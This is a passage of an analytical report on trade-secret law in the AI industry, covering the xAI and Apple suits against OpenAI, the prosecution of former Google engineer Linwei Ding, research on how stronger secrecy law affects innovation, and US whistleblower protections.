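On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of acquiring secrets by poaching staff. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* describes a complaint about eight former employees, two of whom allegedly stole source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI received or used any secret.

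Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims, did not get them, and filed a new version in March. Lin dismissed that too on 15 June, this time without permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI has appealed, arguing in its opening brief of 24 August that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" and showed bad actors how to avoid liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

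#### When the hiring company is liable

Lin's rulings separate a recruit's conduct from the new employer's. Tishler (2026), a trade-secret litigator, explains that the hiring company must itself have misappropriated something. A new employee's continued possession of a former employer's files is not enough if nobody has used them.

xAI therefore tried to show that OpenAI had encouraged the theft. It relied partly on a text message reading "nw" that the recruiter had sent to Li. xAI read this as an excited "no way", while OpenAI insists that it meant "no worries". Lin found that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that anyone at OpenAI had asked for the files or opened them. She also ruled that asking a new hire about past work is a routine part of recruitment and does not amount to encouraging theft.

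An employer can sometimes be liable for what its staff do in the course of their jobs, even if managers did not know. xAI's argument on this basis failed because the alleged copying took place before the employees joined OpenAI, and xAI had no evidence that they used the secrets after joining, as Schrager reported in the *Daily Journal*. The order keeping Li out of OpenAI made such use harder for xAI to prove, because someone who never worked there could not have used the code there. A timely injunction protects the secret but can leave the owner without a case against the rival.

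xAI has a fair complaint about the evidence. A company cannot look inside a competitor until a judge allows its case to proceed, and under Lin's rulings the judge will not allow that without facts about what the competitor did. Even with access, use can be hard to prove, because a stolen training method may leave no recognisable trace in the finished model. But the alternative also has a high cost. If eight departures were enough to open a rival's files, almost any AI company could force its way into almost any other, and people would find it harder to change jobs.

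Owners can sometimes prove use of a trade secret indirectly. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* cites a dispute between the self-driving car company WeRide and AllRide, a rival founded by former WeRide executives who had allegedly copied WeRide's source code. Judge Edward Davila granted an injunction in 2019, partly because AllRide had progressed implausibly fast. He later ruled against AllRide outright for destroying evidence.

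A recruit's conviction for theft could also change such a case. In comments that Beck Reed Riden republished, Tishler suggested that a government-backed record of theft would shift the question from whether xAI's secrets were stolen to "what did OpenAI know, and when did it know it?"

### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Davila is now hearing Apple's case against OpenAI, which has gone better for the owner. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that a former employee kept his work laptop and exploited an authentication bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). It also alleged that OpenAI urged job candidates to disclose sensitive information during recruitment, as So (2026) reports in *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*. If Apple proves this, it will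 have the evidence of the hiring company's own conduct that xAI lacked. One of the individual defendants, Tang Tan, is OpenAI's chief hardware officer, so his conduct is easier to attribute to the company than a new engineer's would be.

In August Apple named at least 11 more former employees it believed had kept or used its information and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

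At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction but called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple now says the court has ordered OpenAI to stop using the information. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, Inquisitr reports.

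Apple obtained a practical restriction about three months after suing and nine months before the trial date. That is fast compared with a leak prosecution, but a restriction helps only if only a few people still have the information.

In its countersuit, OpenAI argues more generally that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, and can then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of stealing whatever remains there. Apple says its case concerns deliberate theft, not files kept by accident. If OpenAI is right, leaving Apple exposes employees to a lawsuit more than taking its secrets does, so the threat mainly deters them from changing jobs.

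### What happened when states strengthened trade-secret law

Economists have studied stronger trade-secret laws using the same method as in the NDA studies. Ivan Png, in *Law and Innovation* (2017), found that companies spent more on research after their states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The increase was mainly among large companies and those in high-technology industries. This fits the usual argument for such laws, that companies invest more in ideas they expect to keep to themselves.

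Companies also became more secretive. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents*, Png found that stronger trade-secret law reduced patenting. Bernhard Ganglmair and Imke Reimers found that companies shifted away from patenting processes, which outsiders often cannot see in the finished product. AI training methods are such processes. Yinghua Li, Yupeng Lin and Liandong Zhang found in a 2018 study that companies revealed less about who their customers were when state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

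Png and Sampsa Samila also linked court rulings in favour of the doctrine to fewer job moves among engineers and scientists. Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay (2018) found that the doctrine made inventors less innovative, as measured by their patents. Their evidence fitted better with a loss of motivation, since inventors who cannot easily leave have less reason to impress other employers, than with ideas spreading less when inventors stay put. Some of the decline may also be due to companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them.

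Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk (2019) found that when courts rejected the doctrine, companies spent more on social responsibility, including better treatment of employees, apparently to persuade them to stay and to keep company secrets. This suggests that companies see loyalty as a partial substitute for legal threats.

#### Why fewer job moves do not mean fewer leaks

These studies measured research spending, patents and job changes rather than leaks. All three can change while the number of stolen files stays the same. Higher research spending shows at most that companies felt safer.

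Most people who change jobs take nothing they shouldn't. Suppose 1,000 engineers change jobs each year and 20 of them take files. If a stricter law prevents 100 of those moves at random, it prevents on average two thefts and 98 innocent moves. It could prevent even fewer thefts if the people who stay are mostly those who respect the law, since someone willing to steal may also be willing to risk a lawsuit.

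An employee who stays can still talk to a reporter, sell information to a foreign government or describe a training method to a friend. Lower mobility probably does reduce how much know-how people carry in their heads to competitors, but much of that is general skill, which the law deliberately leaves people free to use elsewhere.

Direct evidence about would-be thieves is scarce and comes mostly from lawsuits. Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleges that a senior engineer used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to plan his move to a rival and ignored its warnings that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. If the allegation is true, the warnings did not deter him, but court records leave out engineers who heeded similar warnings, because they gave their employers no reason to sue.

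### Why these suits rarely reach press sources

An employee who gives a trade secret to a newspaper discloses it without consent, and the statutes contain no general exception for the press. In practice, companies have much more reason to sue when the secret goes to a competitor. The competitor has money, a court can stop it from using the secret, and its hires are known. An anonymous source may be impossible to identify and has usually made no profit for the company to recover, and by the time the company sues, the secret is already public.

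Constitutional law protects publishers as well. Robert Lane ran a website for Ford enthusiasts and posted confidential company documents from anonymous sources. In 1999 a federal judge refused to stop him from publishing Ford's trade secrets, because such an order would have been a prior restraint. When Apple tried to find out who had told two websites about an unreleased music device, a California appeals court ruled in 2006 that the state's protection for journalists' sources covered the sites.

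This protection is weaker for someone who takes part in the theft. In July 2025 Apple sued Jon Prosser, a YouTuber who had shown viewers the design of unreleased iPhone software, alleging that he had planned with a friend to break into an Apple employee's development phone. A reporter who only receives a document is much better protected, but the employee who sent it could still be liable.

The owner would also have difficulty suing over leaked safety evidence. A leaked training recipe is valuable to competitors, whereas a test showing that a model deceives its users may hurt the company mainly because customers and regulators learn about it. The company would have to convince a judge that the result has economic value because rivals don't know it. It could succeed if the test revealed how the model works, but suing would also confirm publicly that the document was genuine. The 2016 Act gives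 immunity for some confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but not for sending the test result to a newspaper. The company would probably find it easier to sue the source under an NDA.

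## The Economic Espionage Act and the Google engineer's case

A company can sue someone who steals its secrets, but only prosecutors can seek a prison sentence. Before 1996, US federal prosecutors had to charge trade-secret thieves under laws written for wire fraud or for stolen goods that crossed state lines. Those laws were a poor fit when the thief had only a copy and the owner still had the original. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made trade-secret theft a federal crime. It covers copying, downloading or emailing a secret without permission, and knowingly receiving a stolen one. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties, so a thief can go to prison without passing anything on.

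### The two offences

Section 1831 of the Act, which covers economic espionage, applies to anyone who steals a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent, or an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

Section 1832, which covers theft of trade secrets, does not require prosecutors to prove a foreign connection. They must prove that the defendant meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Each count carries a maximum of 10 years in prison and, normally, a maximum fine of $250,000. The definition of a trade secret is much the same as in a civil suit, but prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

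The secret in a section 1832 case must also relate to a product or service in commerce. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had taken code from the bank's high-speed trading system, because the bank never meant to sell the system. Congress amended the Act later that year, so it now also covers internal tools, such as the software an AI developer uses to train its models.

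A leak to a newspaper rarely fits either offence. An engineer who sends a reporter evidence that a model is dangerous usually wants to warn readers and doesn't intend anyone to make money from the evidence. Prosecutors could point out that newspapers profit from stories, but they would have to prove that the engineer acted in order to produce that profit.

Section 1831 could in theory reach further, because it is enough for the leaker to know that a foreign government will benefit, and the benefit need not be economic. Someone who posts an unreleased model's weights on the internet almost certainly knows that foreign governments will download them. Prosecutors do not appear to have tried this theory, and it would raise free speech objections if the leaker aimed to inform the public.

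### How the files left Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Google logged file transfers and had a system for detecting suspicious ones. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

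The government's final count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the networking that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the charges were plans for the hardware and software used to train models, not the weights of any model.

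Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China that winter and helped Rongshu raise money. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about either company. On 24 November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme. A few days later he circulated a company document that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

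Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

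Google discovered the full extent of the copying only on 29 December, after learning about the Beijing pitch and searching Ding's network history. It also checked security footage and found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it seem he was there. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

Google took more than 19 months from the first upload to find out what Ding had done, even though it logged its staff's file transfers throughout. Ding was also careless, and might well have caught his flight if he had stayed away from a public conference and uploaded nothing from China.

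### Fourteen convictions and seven acquittals

Prosecutors divided the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. The defence argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. His lawyers said he had copied notes to remember his own work. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. On 29 January 2026 the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

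The lack of a recipient was not a defence to either charge. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had already ruled in 2025 that a theft can violate section 1831 even if no foreign government sponsored it and the thief disclosed nothing, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors needed to prove only that Ding intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit.

Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions on 29 June. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage.

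#### When the intent had to exist

Criminal law generally requires a defendant to have the guilty state of mind at the time of the act. The thefts that prosecutors described to the jury took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese government dated from the following autumn and winter. It included a presentation that cited Chinese AI policy, an application to a state talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo that listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

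Prosecutors argued that if Ding courted the Chinese government in late 2023, a jury could infer that he might have been planning to do so since May 2022. Chhabria thought this was a guess, because a person can steal plans to start a company and decide only later who its customers should be.

In December 2023, while Ding was seeking state support, he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer, which gave prosecutors an act with better timing. But Chhabria considered the theft complete by April, and he said prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a separate theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences. Prosecutors in a future case can avoid it by telling the jury about each act of copying and the intent behind it.

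Chhabria was not persuaded by the later evidence either. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the state, and nothing indicated that he meant to give it the secrets. This reasoning is more debatable than the reasoning about timing, because a government that buys better computing presumably benefits from it.

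Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), the lawyers Christine Adams and Tony Brown note that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A chaotic series of uploads is weaker evidence of a plan to serve a foreign state than an organised one.

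### A year in prison, less a day

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. The sentence being under a year may matter more to Ding, a Chinese citizen, than the fine, because US immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to fight.

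By October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal like this one, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. When the ruling came out, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

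The Washington Times (2026) calculated that the seven theft counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years and the espionage counts another 105. Ding's sentence was about 1.4% of the maximum for the counts that survived. This comparison overstates how lenient the sentence was, because federal judges seldom impose maximum terms one after another, especially for what is really one course of conduct, and the sentencing guidelines depend heavily on the loss the thief caused or intended.

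The loss is hard to estimate. Prosecutors said the technology represented a decade of work and millions of dollars of investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Its value to a competitor could be quite different. As an invented example, if the plans saved a large company one month of work by 100 engineers, each costing $500,000 a year, they would be worth about $4.2 million to it. That is nearly 20 times the sum of Ding's restitution and the larger of the two reported fines. But Zhisuan was a small start-up without Google's chips or data centres, and nobody showed that it had used the files, so the plans may have been worth almost nothing to Ding.

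Sentences for similar thefts have been both longer and shorter. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, an engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, some of them about sensors that detect missile launches. He received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine for one count of trade-secret theft. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports a sentence of time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor design data.

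### What a future thief might learn

A thief who looked only at the sentence would expect about a year in prison for stealing a leading AI company's plans. If Nagin is right that the first months of a prison term provide most of the deterrence, a ten-year sentence would not have deterred many more people. Google's 19-month delay in finding the uploads is a bigger problem, because thieves can infer from it that they are unlikely to be caught quickly. After this case, companies have good reason to search their logs more often, which would improve their chances of catching a thief early.

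Ding also lost his job at Google, spent two and a half years under investigation and prosecution, and now has a felony record. Few large American technology companies are likely to hire him. This may matter much less to someone planning a career in China.

The acquittal shows that a thief who leaves foreign governments out of the pitch, at least until the copying is finished, faces up to 10 years a count instead of 15. The lower maximum is unlikely to influence many decisions, since few thieves know the difference between the two sections and the actual sentence was far below either limit.

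The US government has since imposed sanctions, which do not depend on a jury. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus on 19 October 2026. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

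The law went unused for three years until February 2026, when the first sanctions were imposed on Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, along with its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions may do more than prison to discourage the people who fund or buy from a thief, because investors have money to lose in the United States and are usually beyond the reach of its courts. But sanctions will deter only investors who want American capital, and an investor cannot easily tell whether a founder's plans came from a former employer.

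### How many cases the Act has produced

Prosecutors use the Act sparingly. The legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim, working with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, counted 190 cases against 276 individuals between 1996 and 2020, or about eight a year. There are far more civil suits. Most cases under the Act involve section 1832 alone. A section 1831 charge requires approval from senior officials in Washington and evidence about a foreign government that may be unavailable or secret.

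The sentences range widely, as these examples show.

| Defendant | Position | Convicted of | Original prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu | Chinese intelligence officer | Conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage (2021) | 20 years |
| Dongfan Chung | Former Boeing engineer | Economic espionage (2009) | 15 years 8 months |
| Xiaorong You | Former Coca-Cola chemist | Economic espionage (2021) | 14 years |
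| Chenguang Gong | Engineer | Theft of trade secrets (2025) | 3 years 10 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | General Electric engineer | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage (2022) | 2 years |
| Hao Zhang | Former chip engineer, then a professor in China | Economic espionage (2020) | 18 months |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google engineer | Theft of trade secrets (2020) | 18 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google engineer | Theft of trade secrets (2026) | 12 months less a day |

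An espionage conviction does not guarantee a long sentence. The longest sentences went to an intelligence officer and to Chung, whose home held letters from Chinese aviation officials asking for information. Zheng received two years, although the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) rejected his argument that the evidence against him was insufficient.

Before Ding, the Chinese state-backed chipmaker Fujian Jinhua had also defeated a section 1831 charge in front of a judge. In 2018 prosecutors accused it of conspiring to steal memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. Fujian Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. Fujian Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and in 2024 the judge acquitted it. Its ties to a foreign government were about as close as a company's can be, so the problem was proving that it knowingly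 took part in the theft.

### The China Initiative

In April 2025, long before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft linked to China. It soon expanded to university scientists who had not declared Chinese funding or jobs, and prosecutors charged many of them with fraud or false statements. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published a database of 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Only a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About nine in ten defendants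 were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate is low partly because many of the accused, including alleged hackers, were in China and will probably never stand trial.

Several of the university cases failed in court. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was charged with hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the jury could not agree and that the judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive the agency about the grants. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute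 but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

#### Scientists who had broken no law

Surveys suggest that the initiative frightened many people who had done nothing illegal. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022 and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% intended to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability if they made a mistake on the forms.

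People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could be too high for Chinese-descent scientists as a whole. A 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 allows a comparison because it included other scientists too. About 51% of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. Some of that fear must come from other events in those years, including anti-Asian violence during the pandemic and a separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health against undeclared foreign ties. But worries about grant forms and surveillance are specific, and the prosecutions are their obvious source.

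Kim's earlier research gives some reason for the fear. In cases from 1997 to 2015, about one in five Asian defendants charged under the Act was never proved guilty of a serious crime, roughly twice the rate for others. Convicted Asian defendants also received sentences about twice as long on average. Kim inferred ethnicity from names, and the crimes may have differed in ways he could not measure, so the gap in sentences does not by itself prove bias. The gap in failed cases is a stronger sign of bias, because it suggests that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence when the suspect was Asian.

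This is close to the worst outcome for deterrence. If innocent people think they might be prosecuted anyway, staying honest protects them less, and a researcher can reduce the risk only by avoiding China, federal money or the United States. This matters particularly to AI companies. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. If fear drives some of them to China, they will legally take with them much of the knowledge the Act is supposed to keep in the country.

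### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have laws protecting technologies they consider vital to the nation. These laws punish taking the technology abroad even if no foreign government is involved. Ding planned to use Google's designs at a company in Shanghai. Under a law of this kind, prosecutors would not have needed to prove what he intended for the Chinese state. The espionage charges against him failed on that question.

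Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect "national core key technologies," which include advanced chip manufacturing. The penalty is five to 12 years in prison for stealing such a secret for China or another foreign power, and three to 10 years for stealing it for use outside Taiwan.

Prosecutors first used these provisions in a case over the 2-nanometre process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors alleged that he asked former colleagues for confidential details, which they let him photograph. They said he wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's machines so that TSMC would buy them for the new process. TSMC noticed unusual access to its files and reported it. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people and asked for sentences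 of 14, nine and seven years. That December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, accusing it of failing to prevent the theft.

Unlike in Ding's case, the alleged beneficiary was a company from a friendly country that wanted to sell equipment to the victim, yet prosecutors still asked for 14 years. Charging the subsidiary also matters because a fine gives the new employer a reason to watch what recruits bring with them. In the civil courts, by contrast, xAI failed to hold OpenAI liable for its recruits' conduct.

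Under South Korea's industrial technology law, in place since 2006, anyone who leaks a national core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 set the maximum fine at 6.5 billion won, about $4.7 million at the time. It also lowered the burden on prosecutors, who used to have to prove that the defendant's purpose was to have the technology used abroad and now have to prove only that the defendant knew it would be.

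For years Korean courts sentenced far more lightly than the statute suggests. According to the Federation of Korean Industries, trial courts decided 33 cases under the law in 2021. They acquitted in about 60% of them, suspended the sentence in another 27%, and imposed prison in only two. The average term for leaking technology abroad was about 15 months in 2022, close to Ding's. In 2024 the country's sentencing commission raised its recommended maximum for leaking a national core technology abroad to 18 years. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

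It is too early to tell whether the heavier sentences deter anyone, because such leaks take years to discover. In December 2025, Korean prosecutors charged ten more people over Samsung technology that had allegedly reached CXMT. They said one researcher had copied out hundreds of steps of the manufacturing process by hand before leaving Samsung in 2016.

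## Whistleblower law that overrides company secrecy

Under the Economic Espionage Act's whistleblower exception, an engineer can reveal trade secrets when confidentially telling a prosecutor that a company is breaking the law. The disclosure is not a crime under the Act, and the company cannot win a trade-secret suit over it. Other laws limit company secrecy by voiding contract terms or by forbidding retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for a disclosure. In the deterrence model, these laws reduce the harm a person can expect from telling particular recipients.

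| Law | Who can use it | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Trade secrets, to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret liability |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations | SEC staff | The SEC can penalise whoever impedes the report |
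| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of public companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Staff who report to the SEC | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employees except supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions, officials, often the press | Reinstatement, back pay |
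| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected breaches of any law or regulation | Public agencies, or managers who can investigate | Damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal costs |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (Britain) | Most workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to people or the environment | The employer, regulators, sometimes the press | Compensation with no upper limit |

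### Immunity for trade secrets

Congress added the immunity in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. According to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it protects a disclosure made in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", though the violation need not be a crime.

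Employers have to mention the immunity in any agreement with staff or contractors about confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it cannot collect its legal fees or the extra damages for wilful misappropriation from anyone it failed to notify, according to GovInfo.

The first court to apply the immunity gave it little force. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, took boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after hours in September 2016, days after company lawyers had interviewed him about how it handled claims. He returned the laptop and gave the documents to his own lawyer. Unum sued, and the judge refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim because Loftus had not filed a whistleblower suit and it was unclear what he had taken or whether he had other plans for it. The judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to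 the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to anyone else without permission.

Peter Menell, a law professor who had studied how trade-secret law should treat whistleblowers, attacked the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). An immunity is supposed to end a lawsuit at the start, because the cost of defending one is enough to silence most people. He argued that an employee who swears to a proper purpose should be safe unless the company has concrete evidence of an improper one. He also noted that the order presumably stopped Loftus from giving the documents to the government, which Congress wanted to encourage. Unum's worry was reasonable, since a thief could also leave files with a lawyer and claim to be investigating something. But the judge could have told the lawyer to keep the documents safe without keeping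 them from the government.

In 2018, Wendy Christian made what *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) describes as apparently the first successful use of the immunity. She was suing her former employer, the drug company Lannett, for discrimination. During the case, her lawyers produced more than 22,000 pages of Lannett's documents, and the company countersued. The judge dismissed Lannett's trade-secret claim because she had given the documents to her lawyers for a lawsuit that he could examine.

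The two rulings are compatible, but together they leave the immunity weakest for someone who is still asking a lawyer whether there is anything to report. In a later case, a court let a claim by the building-materials company Argos proceed because the company alleged that much of what a former employee took was unrelated to the fraud suit he had brought on the government's behalf. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* warns that if employers can avoid the immunity just by calling some of the documents irrelevant, the immunity will protect hardly anyone from a retaliatory suit.

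The immunity also covers only trade-secret law, so a company can still try suing for breach of an NDA.

### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

Since August 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited any action to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking this rule with its exit agreements. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements required staff to give up any whistleblower award. An AI developer that misleads investors about its safety tests could be violating securities law, so its staff could report that to the SEC whatever their NDAs say.

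The SEC brought its first case in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000. By November 2024 it had brought 32, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Eleven of them came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over agreements with its clients.

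Enforcement since then is harder to track. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million, mostly for failing to fix weaknesses in its trading models. Violating the whistleblower rule was a secondary charge. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives no count of cases under the rule.

In May 2026, the SEC brought a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found that about 148 departing employees had signed agreements that let them talk to the SEC but waived any whistleblower award. The company paid $148,000, which Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) calculates as $1,000 per agreement. The SEC was not aware of any attempt to enforce the waiver or of anyone who had stayed silent because of it, and Foot Locker had started removing it before the SEC contacted the company.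 The law firm Pillsbury considers it notable that the SEC acted even though there was no apparent fraud or harm to investors.

So the SEC still enforces the rule, even against fairly harmless wording. But Foot Locker had annual sales of about $8 billion, and a penalty of this size gives a large company little reason to check its contracts. The money also goes to the US Treasury, so the people who signed the contracts get none of it.

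### Protection from retaliation

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An employee who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which also handles retaliation claims under more than 20 federal laws. If the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days, the employee can go to federal court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that employees need to show that their report contributed to their dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The Act mostly does not cover staff of private companies, which leaves a large gap at AI start-ups.

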